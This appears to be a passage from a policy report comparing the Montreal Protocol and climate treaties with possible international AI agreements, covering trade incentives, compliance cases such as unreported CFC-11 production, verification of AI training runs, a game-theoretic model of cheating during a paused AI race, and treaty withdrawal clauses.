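The United States would be $8.2 billion better off outside the coalition without the tariff, but $44.1 billion better off inside with it. Most of the difference comes from what the United States would gain as a member by taxing goods from nonmembers. These gains would shrink as more countries joined. Without them, joining would still be better, but by only $7.4 billion.

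In the model, large importers profit from a small tariff because it pushes down the prices that foreign sellers receive. This makes the threat easier to carry out, since members would want to impose the penalty. But they would profit at outsiders' expense, which would give outsiders a strong reason to retaliate. Nordhaus assumed that they would not. If they did, members would lose some exports and the club would become less attractive, especially in its early years, when much of the world was still outside.

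Later models support part of his argument. Farid Farrokhi and Ahmad Lashkaripour, who used a more detailed model of trade, found that taxing the carbon in imports does little to stop free riding, while tariffs that countries can escape by joining a club can produce large emissions cuts. In *Tiered Climate Clubs*, Iverson (2024) added a second tier of countries, which avoid the tariff by charging a fixed fraction of the first tier's average carbon price. When a first-tier country raises its price, second-tier countries must therefore raise theirs too. In his estimates, the United States and the EU form a stable first tier and set a carbon price equal to 60% of the worldwide damage from a tonne of emissions. Emissions cuts are four and a half times as large as they would be without coordination. This result depends on the United States being a founder, and it would be hard to recruit because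 it has no national carbon price.

Trade law is another obstacle. WTO members must normally treat each other's goods equally and may not ban imports, though the rules allow exceptions for measures such as those that protect health or conserve natural resources. The ozone treaty's trade bans could have conflicted with these rules, but no country had brought a case against them by 1997. Almost every country that could have complained had joined the treaty, and outsiders that met its limits were exempt. Because the bans applied to the goods that caused the harm, they were also much easier to defend than a climate tariff on an outsider's shirts and furniture would be.

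Poor countries have a further objection, because most of them did little to cause climate change and a tariff would make them choose between paying for cuts and losing export income. In 12% of Nordhaus's results, regions did worse than they would have under no agreement. Iverson's second tier would reduce the burden on poor countries, but they would still be paying to avoid a penalty that richer countries designed.

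### The EU's carbon border charge

The EU's carbon border charge resembles a climate club, but its main purpose is to stop European factories from losing business to foreign rivals that pay nothing for their emissions. It covers steel, cement, iron, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers have to report the emissions from making these goods and buy a certificate for each tonne emitted, at the price of a permit in the EU's carbon market. They can deduct any carbon price the producer has already paid abroad.

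The charge has had little direct effect on importers' cash so far because sales of certificates for 2026 imports do not begin until February 2027. The first bills will be much lower than later ones, because the EU still gives its own producers many free permits and reduces the charge on imports to match. Suppose a foreign steelmaker emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, the EU's standard for free permits is 1.5 tonnes, and a permit costs €80. In 2026, the reduction covers 97.5% of the standard, so the importer owes about €43 per tonne of steel. In 2034, when the free permits end, the importer would owe €160.

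The deduction gives other governments a reason to price carbon themselves. If an exporter's government charges €50 a tonne, it collects money that would otherwise go to the EU. In 2025 Turkey passed a law that provides for a carbon market, and China extended its own market to steel, cement and aluminium. Both governments had been planning carbon markets for years, so the European charge was at most one of their reasons.

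Other responses have been hostile. Russia began a WTO dispute over the charge in May 2025. At COP31 in November 2026, many developing countries complained that the proposed Antalya pact did too little about the harm from such trade measures, as Chatterjee and Kung reported. Governments at the conference also failed to agree on the work of a forum that considers how one country's climate policies affect other economies.

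The charge puts much less pressure on governments than Nordhaus's tariff would. It applies only to the carbon in a few kinds of imported goods, so a country that makes 100 million tonnes of steel and sells 5 million to Europe pays on a twentieth of its output. The country can also lower the charge by sending Europe its cleanest steel and using the rest at home. Europe could put far more pressure on other governments by taxing all its imports from them, but that would also provoke much more retaliation.

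### Why climate finance is harder

Rich countries have also offered money for climate action, on a much larger scale than for ozone. In 2009 they promised $100 billion a year by 2020, but reached that level two years late. At COP29 in Baku in 2024, governments agreed on a goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035. One year at that level would equal sixty times the total donors had paid into the Multilateral Fund by November 2023. Developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion a year, which the final text mentions only as a wider aim for finance from all sources.

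Climate funding is expensive, and rich countries have never agreed on how to divide the cost among themselves, so each can say that it has done its share. They count loans that poorer countries have to repay, as well as grants, toward their contributions. The incremental cost of a project is also disputed, because a country might have built a solar plant anyway to get cheap electricity. The incremental cost was much clearer when a CFC factory converted to another chemical.

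Developing countries that took money for ozone also had to meet fixed limits. Under the Paris Agreement, countries write their own pledges, so donors cannot be sure what extra cuts their money will produce. Developing countries cannot be sure the money will come, and each side can use the other's broken promises to excuse its own. Developing countries also complained about how the Antalya pact treated the commitment to triple the money for adapting to a warmer climate. Chatterjee and Kung also reported that one developing country accused European governments of hypocrisy because they were calling for an end to fossil fuels while turning to Africa for gas.

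### What an AI coalition could withhold or offer

Several proposals for AI agreements use trade much as Article 4 does. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation to certify whether states enforce common safety standards. To be certified, a state would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states, as Scholefield and colleagues explain.

Trager and colleagues suggested restricting imports of any goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified states, and exports of specialised chips to those states. The import rule would have the same problem as a ban on electronics made with CFCs, because a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a gearbox. If most companies use AI somewhere in their work, the rule would either cover nearly all trade or depend on what exporters chose to declare.

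Chips are easier to control because they are physical goods from only a few makers. Under the same proposal, a company would need a licence to train a model above a compute threshold, and data centre owners would refuse to serve unlicensed developers. But chips already delivered keep working after a state loses its certification. A state that expects to be cut off can also stockpile chips or develop its own, so restricting exports can weaken the threat of further restrictions. For example, the United States gave the Chinese government another reason to support domestic chipmakers when it began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in 2022.

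A coalition could also deny access to its markets. The EU's AI Act already bars noncompliant systems from the EU market. Scholefield and colleagues think similar rules in the leading AI countries, such as the United States and China, would give other states a powerful incentive to sign. A developer that sells to businesses abroad could lose a lot of revenue this way, but a military laboratory that sells nothing would not.

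The coalition could offer benefits as well. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and benefit-sharing the two most promising incentives, and note that leading states might support sharing because it would enlarge the market for their companies. The main options differ in how useful and how risky they are:

- **Access to models** through a developer's own servers is easy to withdraw, so members can make it conditional. But a government may not want its hospitals or tax office to depend on a foreign supplier that could cut them off, much as India worried about substitutes for CFCs. The offer is also worth less if a similar open-weight model is free to download.
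- **Compute** is more attractive because a country can use it for its own research and industry. If a member receives actual chips, though, they are difficult to take back, and they add to the number of places where someone could train a dangerous model. The Multilateral Fund paid countries to give up dangerous production, whereas this could help them start it.
- **Evaluation expertise** is cheap to share and carries less risk. Governments could fund regional institutes to test models for countries that lack their own specialists. Few states would accept a costly obligation in return for this help alone, but it would make joining easier for those that were already willing.

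Trade threats worked well for ozone partly because countries outside the agreement had little to gain from CFCs compared with the trade they could lose. South Korea gave up a small chemical industry to protect a much larger electronics industry. A state that hopes to lead in AI might instead accept a loss of trade to keep the technology. In the two-state example, a government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% expects to get 70 from racing alone and 40 from mutual restraint, so a penalty of just over 30 would be enough to deter it. If the prize for winning were 1,000 instead of 100 and nothing else changed, racing alone would be worth 880, and the penalty would have to exceed 840. Few trade measures could do that much damage to a large economy, and those that could would also hurt the countries imposing them.

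Each state that joined the ozone treaty made CFCs less valuable to the states still outside it, because they had fewer places to sell them. Adding members to an AI agreement could instead make outsiders more eager to stay out, because if states stop building frontier AI one after another, the last to continue gains a larger lead over the rest. A limit on the strongest models therefore could not rely on trade restrictions to bring in the final holdout.

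Most governments do not expect to build the strongest models. They buy chips and AI services from abroad and want to keep doing so. Their choice is closer to South Korea's. A coalition that controlled the supply could probably persuade many of them to adopt rules on testing and misuse.

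## Checking compliance and revising the rules

A state that joins a treaty to protect its exports, or to get money for new equipment, can still break the treaty's limits. The other members need a way to detect violations and some idea of how they will respond. They also have to revise the limits as scientists and engineers learn more, or they will end up enforcing rules that no longer solve the problem.

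### How the ozone treaty deals with a breach

Each party to the Montreal Protocol reports every year how much of each controlled chemical it made, imported and exported. The previous year's figures are due by the end of September, and the treaty's secretariat compares them with the limits, which is mostly arithmetic. The Multilateral Fund supports ozone offices in 147 developing countries, so even a small government usually has someone whose job is to report the figures.

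Cases of missing figures, or figures above the limit, go to the Implementation Committee, which consists of ten parties, two from each of five world regions. A party can also report itself or another party it suspects of a breach. A government that expects to miss a limit can benefit from reporting itself early, because the committee's first task is to seek an "amicable solution". The usual result is a plan with dates for the country to return to within its limits. All the parties then decide on the plan at their annual meeting. They can offer help, issue a caution, or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in the chemicals with other members.

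Russia tested this procedure in 1995. Industrialised countries had agreed to stop making CFCs by January 1996, but in spring 1995 Russia told the others that it would miss the deadline and asked for several more years. Its economy had collapsed, and it could not draw on the Multilateral Fund because it did not count as a developing country. In December 1995 the parties declined to move the deadline. Over Russia's objections, they recorded that it would be in breach, asked for better data and a detailed plan, and limited its exports of the chemicals to other former Soviet states. They also supported aid from the Global Environment Facility, an international environmental fund, on condition that Russia kept to the plan. Donor governments later helped pay to close the factories, and Russia stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000, almost five years late.

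The delay did harm, because smugglers sold cheap CFCs, some of them Russian, in Western markets during those years. But a harsher response could easily have produced a worse result. Cutting off trade with a government that could not afford to convert its factories would not have given it the money to do so, and it might have left the treaty and kept producing CFCs. The parties used the threat of cutting off trade mainly to keep Russia working on a plan that others were helping to pay for.

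Russia had also admitted the problem. The procedure is much less useful when a country's reports look fine.

### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

Manufacturers once used CFC-11 to blow bubbles into insulating foam. The gas leaks out of old foam for decades, so emissions continue long after production stops and do not by themselves show that anyone is cheating. But they should fall as the gas left in old foam runs out.

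In May 2018, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues calculated in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that average emissions had risen from 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes, plus or minus 5,000. The amount of CFC-11 in the air was still falling, but after 2012 it fell only about half as fast as before. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

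The researchers then had to rule out innocent explanations. Changes in the winds that carry the gas up to the stratosphere, where sunlight destroys it, could explain at most half of the apparent increase. For leaks from old foam to be the cause, the share of the remaining stock that leaked would have had to double within 15 years. If the cause were demolition of old buildings, emissions should have risen first in rich countries, which used the most CFC-11 in the 1970s, yet American emissions had fallen. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was making the gas and not reporting it.

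They had a rough idea where the new emissions came from. Most CFC-11 is emitted in the Northern Hemisphere and takes time to mix into the Southern, so a widening difference in concentration between the two pointed to new emissions in the north. At an observatory on Mauna Loa in Hawaii, autumn air that carried industrial pollution from eastern Asia also began to carry extra CFC-11, which it had not done before 2013.

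Investigators reached factories before scientists had narrowed down the region. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, bought and tested samples of foam ingredients in China and accused 18 companies of using the banned gas, CFC-11. UNEP (2018) responded in June by calling for "decisive action" on illegal production and more research into other possible causes. According to *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024), EIA estimated China's CFC-11 emissions at between 10,300 and 12,200 tonnes a year from 2012 to 2017. It also suggested that foam makers used CFC-11 because their substitute, HCFC-141b, had become expensive. China had begun to phase out HCFC-141b just as stricter building standards took effect. If so, the phase-out of HCFC-141b under the ozone treaty gave companies a reason to violate the treaty's earlier ban on CFC-11.

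Stronger evidence came in 2019 from two monitoring stations close to China, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* explains that researchers used weather records and computer models to work out where polluted air had been before it reached the stations. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) found that eastern mainland China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase coming from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The increase accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise, and nobody has located the source of the rest.

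Scientists later revised the figures and extended them to 2019, when emissions fell sharply.

| CFC-11 emissions, tonnes a year | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 | 7,200 |
| During the increase | 69,000 (2014–2018) | About 15,000 (2014–2017) |
| 2019 | 52,000 | 5,000 |

At a meeting of the parties in July 2018, the Chinese delegation praised the scientific paper but condemned EIA's report as baseless. It suggested scientists could warn the country concerned before publishing. Japan said it might be hard to keep supporting the Multilateral Fund at the same level if developing countries were still producing the gas. By November, China no longer disputed the main point. It acknowledged an "extremely weak" monitoring system and described its inspections of 1,172 companies. The parties asked their expert panels to keep investigating and urged every country, not only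 China, to make sure the phase-out lasted.

The inspectors had found 10 companies with products containing CFC-11, and two production sites with a total of 29.9 tonnes. China Daily, a state newspaper, reported that China had also uncovered 14 cases involving CFC-11 between 2010 and mid-2018, in which it destroyed 84 tonnes. So officials had probably known about some illegal production before the scientists published, but these quantities are tiny compared with an increase in emissions of 7,000 tonnes a year. The amount produced must have been larger still, because most of the gas stays in the foam at first. Inspectors may have missed most of the factories, or many may have closed before anyone arrived.

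Yang credits China's enforcement campaigns with the fall in CFC-11 emissions. The second campaign, in 2019, covered every province and gave inspectors portable detectors. But emissions of two related chemicals from eastern China had begun to fall a year or two before those of CFC-11, which suggests that production was already declining in 2017 and 2018. Publicity and inspections probably ended the remaining production, but they may not have caused the initial decline. Eastern China accounts for roughly 60% of the global fall, so producers elsewhere may have stopped too.

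The unreported production added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the gas stored in foam, most of which will eventually escape. But emissions fell quickly enough to avoid a long delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

The treaty's reporting system did not detect the increase in CFC-11 emissions. Scientists found it through a measurement network that did not rely on government reports, and they published the result about five years after the increase began. That was soon enough for CFC-11 because the ozone layer responds slowly.

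### What the climate treaties can do to a state that misses its target

The Kyoto Protocol had the toughest penalty of any of these treaties. Its compliance committee had one branch that gave advice and another, the enforcement branch, that could impose consequences. A country that emitted more than its allowances covered would lose the excess plus 30% from its allowances for the next period, and could not sell allowances until it was back in good standing. If it had allowances for 460 million tonnes and emitted 480 million, it would lose 26 million tonnes from the next period.

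The penalty depended on the country having a target in the next period. The country would help negotiate that target, so it could ask for one 26 million tonnes looser, or refuse to have one at all. Under the protocol, binding consequences also required an amendment, which the parties never adopted. The enforcement branch had some success with smaller matters. In 2008 it suspended Greece from emissions trading because its system for counting emissions was inadequate, and Greece fixed the system within months. But the branch never applied the 30% penalty to any country, and Canada, which was heading far over its target, withdrew before it could be penalized.

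The Paris Agreement sets no penalty for missing a target. Countries report every two years on their emissions and progress towards their pledges. Experts review the reports, and other governments can ask questions about them in public. A committee of twelve oversees compliance, but the treaty requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". If a country submits no pledge or no report, the committee can open a case and then offer advice, recommend a plan or publish a finding that the country failed to submit. It can look into serious and repeated flaws in a country's reports only with that country's consent. It cannot rule that a pledge is too weak or that a country failed to meet it.

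The Paris Agreement only requires a government that misses its target to admit this in its own report and answer questions about it. Voters, courts and investors may use this information to put further pressure on the government. The weak procedure is consistent with the rest of the treaty, since governments that had insisted on writing their own targets were unlikely to accept fines for missing them. Kyoto's penalty was stronger, but it worked only on countries that wanted to stay in the protocol.

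The ozone procedure worked on Russia because the parties could offer money for a specific set of factories and restrict trade in ozone-depleting substances. Neither climate treaty has a comparable package for a country whose power stations, cars and farms together emit too much.

### How the ozone rules kept up with the science

The Montreal Protocol required its parties to review the limits at least every four years, starting in 1990, and to appoint experts beforehand. Three expert panels now do this work, covering the science of the ozone layer, the effects of ultraviolet radiation, and the technology and its costs. Many members of the technology panel come from industry, so they can tell governments which uses of a chemical already have a substitute and which will need more time. This gives companies some influence but also makes it harder for them to say later that a deadline was impossible.

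Governments can act on the panels' findings through adjustments or amendments. An adjustment changes the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers, and it binds every party about six months after the official notice, without ratification. If the parties cannot reach consensus, they can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. They have never held such a vote, though the possibility of one probably makes a lone objector more willing to compromise. An amendment adds new chemicals or duties and binds only the states that ratify it.

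The main changes, with the deadlines for industrialised countries, were these:

| Meeting | By adjustment | By amendment |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | End CFCs and halons by 2000 | Add carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End halons by 1994 and CFCs by 1996 | Add HCFCs and methyl bromide |
| Montreal, 1997 | End methyl bromide by 2005 | Require licences to trade in the chemicals |
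| Montreal, 2007 | End HCFCs ten years earlier than planned | – |
| Kigali, 2016 | – | Add HFCs |

Governments that joined the Montreal Protocol in 1987 agreed to halve their CFCs. Five years later they were required to stop making them by 1996, because they had accepted in advance that a large majority could tighten their obligations. The Kyoto Protocol's parties had no such power. In December 2012 they agreed on a second round of targets to run until the end of 2020, but the targets required an amendment, which did not enter into force until 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

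The Kigali Amendment shows how well the slower route can work. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced the earlier chemicals, warm the climate but do not harm ozone. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed in 2009 that the ozone treaty should limit them anyway. Officials of the UN climate convention objected that HFC emissions were their responsibility. Supporters answered that the ozone treaty would limit production while the climate treaties dealt with emissions. They also promoted a simple estimate that phasing down HFCs could avoid up to half a degree of warming by 2100. Makers of cooling equipment backed the plan, and donors put together $80 million for countries that acted early. Governments agreed in October 2016 to cut HFCs by 80% to 85% in stages, with the last group of developing countries finishing in 2047.

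By November 2026, 176 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The 22 that have not include Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Libya. They still have time to do so before 2033, when the amendment's ban on trading HFCs with countries that have not ratified it begins. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties met their first targets, and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. One year's fall is weak evidence of a trend, and the largest cuts are still to come.

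In its latest full assessment, from 2022, the scientific panel projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. The panels will have to take account of newer research suggesting that leaks of industrial feedstocks could slow the recovery. Their next reports are due by the end of December 2026, and the parties will consider them in 2027.

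A feedstock is a chemical that a factory uses up in making another chemical. The treaty exempts feedstocks from its limits because the negotiators assumed almost none would escape. Some does escape, during production, transport and use. Factories that make HCFC-22, largely as a feedstock for plastics, also produce HFC-23 as an unwanted by-product. A tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate more than 10,000 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. Reported emissions of HFC-23 dropped substantially around 2014, but measurements of the air did not show the same drop. NRDC cites studies in which eastern and northern China account for 20% to 50% of the gap between reported and measured emissions. China makes 68% of the world's HCFCs, so it is an obvious place to look, but these studies leave at least half of the gap unexplained.

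Closing the exemption would affect large industries that make plastics and newer refrigerants, so some governments would prefer to measure and control the leaks. That may well be the better policy if the measurements are good enough. In November 2025, however, the parties postponed any decision on feedstocks, according to the IISD, a research institute that follows the negotiations.

### The Paris cycle of stocktakes and new pledges

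The Paris Agreement also has a timetable for revision. Every five years governments assess their collective progress in a global stocktake, and two years later they submit new pledges, each of which is supposed to go further than the one before. They completed the first stocktake in Dubai in 2023, and their pledges for 2035 were due in 2025. The next stocktake is in 2028.

If the parties to the ozone treaty conclude from their experts' reports that the limits are too loose, they can tighten them for everyone at the same meeting. The climate parties respond to a finding that their efforts are inadequate by asking one another to do more, and each government decides alone what to offer. The stocktake does not assess individual countries, so a government can agree that the total is inadequate without accepting that its own share is.

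The cycle doesn't change the incentive to free ride, but it still has some value. A government has to announce a new target every five years, and its opponents at home can compare it with the old one. Clean technology also gets cheaper between rounds, so a government may be willing to promise in 2030 what it refused in 2025. If the 2015 negotiations had set a fixed target instead, governments could have treated it as the most they had to do.

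### What inspectors of an AI agreement could check

Anyone can sample the air for evidence that someone is making banned CFCs. Training an AI model leaves no such trace, so inspectors would have to examine equipment and records, most of them on private or government property. They would be most confident in their findings about buildings, less confident about chips, less still about what the chips were computing, and least confident about what the tests of a finished model meant.

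A data centre large enough to train a frontier model is hard to overlook because it takes months to build, covers a large area and needs a great deal of electricity. Governments could compare a rival's declared sites with satellite images and information about power supplies. They could be fairly sure of finding the largest sites, but they could not tell from this evidence whether a site was being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

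Chips are small, but very few factories can make the most advanced ones. In *Part III* of their study of verification through AI hardware, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose an international registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centres. Representatives of several countries would watch production, and others would test finished chips chosen at random. If they took apart one chip in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of examining at least one from a faulty batch of 1,000, and a 99% chance for a batch of 5,000. The registry would be most reliable for new chips, since inspectors would have to reconstruct where existing ones had gone.

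Inspectors could check what the chips are doing by auditing the records of training runs and comparing them with the computing power available at the site. Aarne and Petrie also suggest attaching a secure processor to each chip, which could prove certain facts about what the chip had computed without revealing the rest. It might also block prohibited work. They think governments could set up a basic system fairly quickly and a highly reliable one given enough time. But rivals would first have to trust the processor. Aarne and Petrie consider existing commercial designs not secure enough, and a suspicious government might insist on a new design developed jointly, or on parts from both sides that check each other. A treaty signed next year could not rely on such chips. Some computing power would remain outside the system, but Aarne and Petrie expect the amount to be too small to matter much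 for the most powerful models.

Developers' safety tests are the easiest thing to inspect, but their results are the hardest to interpret. An inspector can repeat a test or run a new one that the developer has not seen. However, as Scholefield and colleagues warned, a small change to a question can change the result, so two honest inspectors might disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Members could therefore be much more confident that a developer had done the tests than that the model was safe.

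An AI agreement would therefore be easier to verify if it limited large training runs rather than what models can do. It would also need a source of information that did not depend on governments' own declarations, as the air samples did for ozone. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to provide this information, as they do for nuclear weapons. Intelligence is harder to share than air measurements, and a government can deny an accusation based on secret evidence more easily than China could deny the readings from Gosan.

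### Why a verified pause could have a time limit

It took five years to expose the CFC-11 increase, which would be far too long for AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, November 2026) estimates how much time governments would have. Gan offers his model as a test for agreements such as Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under Plan A, the United States and China would make an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040.

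In Gan's model, a leading country and a follower six months behind it both stop improving their models, while safety research continues. If the follower secretly resumes work as soon as the pause starts, it needs 12 months to catch up. This is longer than its six-month lag because 81% of its progress at first comes from picking up the leader's ideas, and fewer of these remain as the gap narrows. If the follower's own research closes the gap at a steady speed a, and borrowed ideas close a share δ of the remaining gap each month, the time to close an initial gap G is ln(1 + δG/a)/δ.

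The pause stops research on stronger models, but both countries can keep installing more chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. A follower that cheats later therefore starts from the same gap but closes it faster. It would need only 8.6 months to catch up if it cheated after a year of compliance, and 5.7 months after two years. The leader would appear to be as far ahead as before, but it would have less than half the time to notice and respond.

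Gan then asks whether both countries would still want the agreement. He gives each a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 0.6 if it waits while the other cheats. If inspectors detect the cheating in time, the other side resumes development and both get the racing payoff of 1. Compared with racing, a country gets 2.2 more if it cheats successfully and 1.5 more if both comply, so it is better off complying if its chance of escaping detection is below 1.5/2.2, or 68%. Inspectors therefore need only a 32% chance of detecting the cheating before the country catches up.

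As the catch-up time shrinks, countries need more intensive monitoring to have the same chance of detecting a violation. In the example, monitoring that would detect a violation an average of m times a month costs each country 27m. Neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring rate needed | Each country's gain over racing, after paying for monitoring |
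|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | −0.30 |

The gain reaches zero after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months. The example assumes a planned pause of 36 months, and the pause in Plan A would last 60 months.

That date depends heavily on the assumptions. The agreement can last 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much, but it cannot start if monitoring costs twice as much. If the leader needs two months to restart its own programme after an alarm, the limit falls to 10.9 months. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research makes cooperation more valuable and extends the limit to 25.5 months. Countries that are closer to equal have less time. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind catches up in 4.4 months,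 so an agreement is impossible at the original monitoring cost but possible at half that cost.

Greater danger can also stop an agreement from holding. Under the much higher risks in the scenario on which Gan based his model, a race from the start has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would rather let a cheating rival get ahead than resume the race, so its threat to resume is not believable. Safety research makes the threat believable after about six months, and the agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4.

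Gan presents these numbers as illustrations, so month 18.9 is not a basis for planning a treaty. He chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and he had no data for estimating what governments would gain by controlling the technology. In his main example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the final stage first after its scheduled restart. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. The model also leaves out false alarms and treats the resources spent as the only cost of monitoring. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Gan discusses, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself weaken a country's security. Including that effect in the model would shorten the agreement or prevent it.

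A 32% chance of detection is enough to make a calculating government indifferent between cheating and complying, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10% at the start of the pause would require monitoring six times as intensive, which would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Governments that want to prevent cheating, and not just make it unprofitable, need much cheaper monitoring than Gan assumed.

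The basic mechanism does not depend on these numbers. If compute keeps growing while research is paused, a violation takes less time to succeed, and inspections that were once fast enough become too slow. Governments could tighten the inspection standard on a schedule, or end the pause before violations become too quick to catch. They could also limit the number of new chips each side installs, so that the catch-up time shrinks more slowly. In the model, it would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing. Limiting chips would be a greater burden on both countries, but inspectors are better at counting chips than at auditing research.

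An AI agreement would need a way to update its thresholds without waiting for members to ratify each change, similar to the ozone treaty's adjustments. Aarne and Petrie expect governments to renegotiate their definition of an AI-relevant chip as technology changes. A review every four years suited refrigerants but may be too infrequent for AI. In Gan's example, an AI agreement would stop being worthwhile after less than two years.

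### Signs that a regime is failing

Late reports are usually the first sign of weakening compliance, because a government can delay a report without openly breaking a rule. When the Paris Agreement's pledges for 2035 fell due in February 2025, fewer than 20 of its 195 parties had submitted one. Many others did so later in the year, but governments evidently did not fear the consequences of missing the date. A late report is more worrying from a large emitter than from a poor country, which may only lack staff, a problem that money can fix.

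Measurements that disagree with governments' reports are a more serious sign, though they also show that somebody is measuring. The ozone regime has had two such cases within a decade, involving CFC-11 and HFC-23, and Yang notes that methyl bromide has since raised similar questions. In regions without monitoring stations, such discrepancies go undetected. The first item in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025) concerns improving regional monitoring of the air, seven years after the CFC-11 case showed how much depended on two stations in South Korea and Japan. At the same meeting, a dispute over who should fill an Eastern European seat on the Implementation Committee, which judges governments' reports, held up the proceedings.

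Outdated limits are easy to miss because every party can still be in full compliance with them. Nitrous oxide, which comes mainly from fertilised soil, now does more damage to ozone each year than any other gas that people emit, but the Montreal Protocol does not limit it. In July 2026 a proposal to bring it under the treaty failed for lack of consensus, according to the trade publication Refindustry. The ozone layer can probably tolerate a few more years of delay, but a compute limit for AI would probably be badly out of date if it went unrevised for that long.

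## When a major power refuses to join or leaves

A state can escape a treaty's limits without cheating. It can refuse to join, and most treaties let a party leave if it gives enough notice.

### What withdrawal clauses allow

| Treaty | Earliest notice | Length of notice | Reasons required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Four years after the first limits bind the state | One year | None |
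| Paris Agreement | Three years after the agreement enters into force for the state | One year | None |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Any time | Three months | A statement of "extraordinary events" |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, has the shortest notice period of the three, at three months, although its subject is the most dangerous. A government that thinks its neighbour is building a bomb will not wait a year to respond. The treaty instead makes leaving awkward by requiring a state to tell the UN Security Council which events have endangered its "supreme interests", under Article X in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Only North Korea has done so. It gave notice in 1993, suspended it before it took effect, and left in 2003, though Finke notes that many parties do not recognise the withdrawal.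 No state has used the Montreal Protocol's exit clause, UNEP's *Article 19*.

An exit clause can bring in states that would otherwise stay out. Suppose a treaty is worth $1 billion a year to a government for ten years, but there is a one-in-four chance that circumstances change as soon as it joins and the treaty costs it $4 billion a year instead. If the government can never leave, it expects to lose $2.5 billion overall, so it refuses to join. If it can leave after a year's notice, it expects to gain $6.5 billion.

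Each extra year of notice would cost this government $1 billion on average. But a long notice period also binds its partners, which protects it from a partner that joins, waits for the others to cut, and then leaves. In *Exit, No Exit*, Koremenos and Nau (2010) studied 86 agreements and found longer notice periods where states had more reason to break their promises.

Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, tested whether withdrawal terms attract members. Of the 619 environmental agreements in their collection, about 34% required exactly twelve months' notice, just over a quarter required less, and 36% did not mention notice. States were more likely to sign agreements that required more than twelve months, but this result rests on only roughly a dozen agreements, about 2% of the collection.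 States also preferred the kind of clause they had signed before, which suggests that government lawyers choose partly out of habit.

### Refusals and exits in the climate treaties

The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, so it never had to withdraw. In July 1997, five months before the final negotiation, the Senate voted 95–0 against any climate agreement that set limits for rich countries but not for developing ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy. President Clinton's government signed the protocol in 1998 but never asked the Senate to approve it. In March 2001 President Bush rejected it for the same two reasons. Australia also rejected it in 2002 and ratified it only after a change of government in 2007. The other large developed economies went ahead, and some of them won generous terms. Without the United States, the protocol could not take effect unless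 Russia ratified it.

Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002 and promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level. By 2009 they were about 17% above it. In December 2011 Canada became the first country to give notice under the protocol's withdrawal clause, which has the same terms as the Paris Agreement's. Its government said staying would mean buying about C$14 billion of allowances from abroad, and that a treaty without limits for the United States and China could not work. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, just over two weeks before Canada's target period ended. The cost of missing the target was probably the main reason, but the American refusal to ratify mattered too. Canada had already matched its emissions pledge for 2020 to the American one because the two economies trade so much with each other.

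Japan and Russia stayed in the Kyoto Protocol but announced in 2010 that they would not accept new targets after the first set, which covered 2008 to 2012, expired. Japan argued that the protocol covered little more than a quarter of world emissions. The refusals reduced that share further, since the states that did take second-period targets, chiefly the EU and Australia, accounted for only about 15%. When a treaty's duties expire, any member can avoid further ones by declining to renew them, regardless of the treaty's withdrawal terms.

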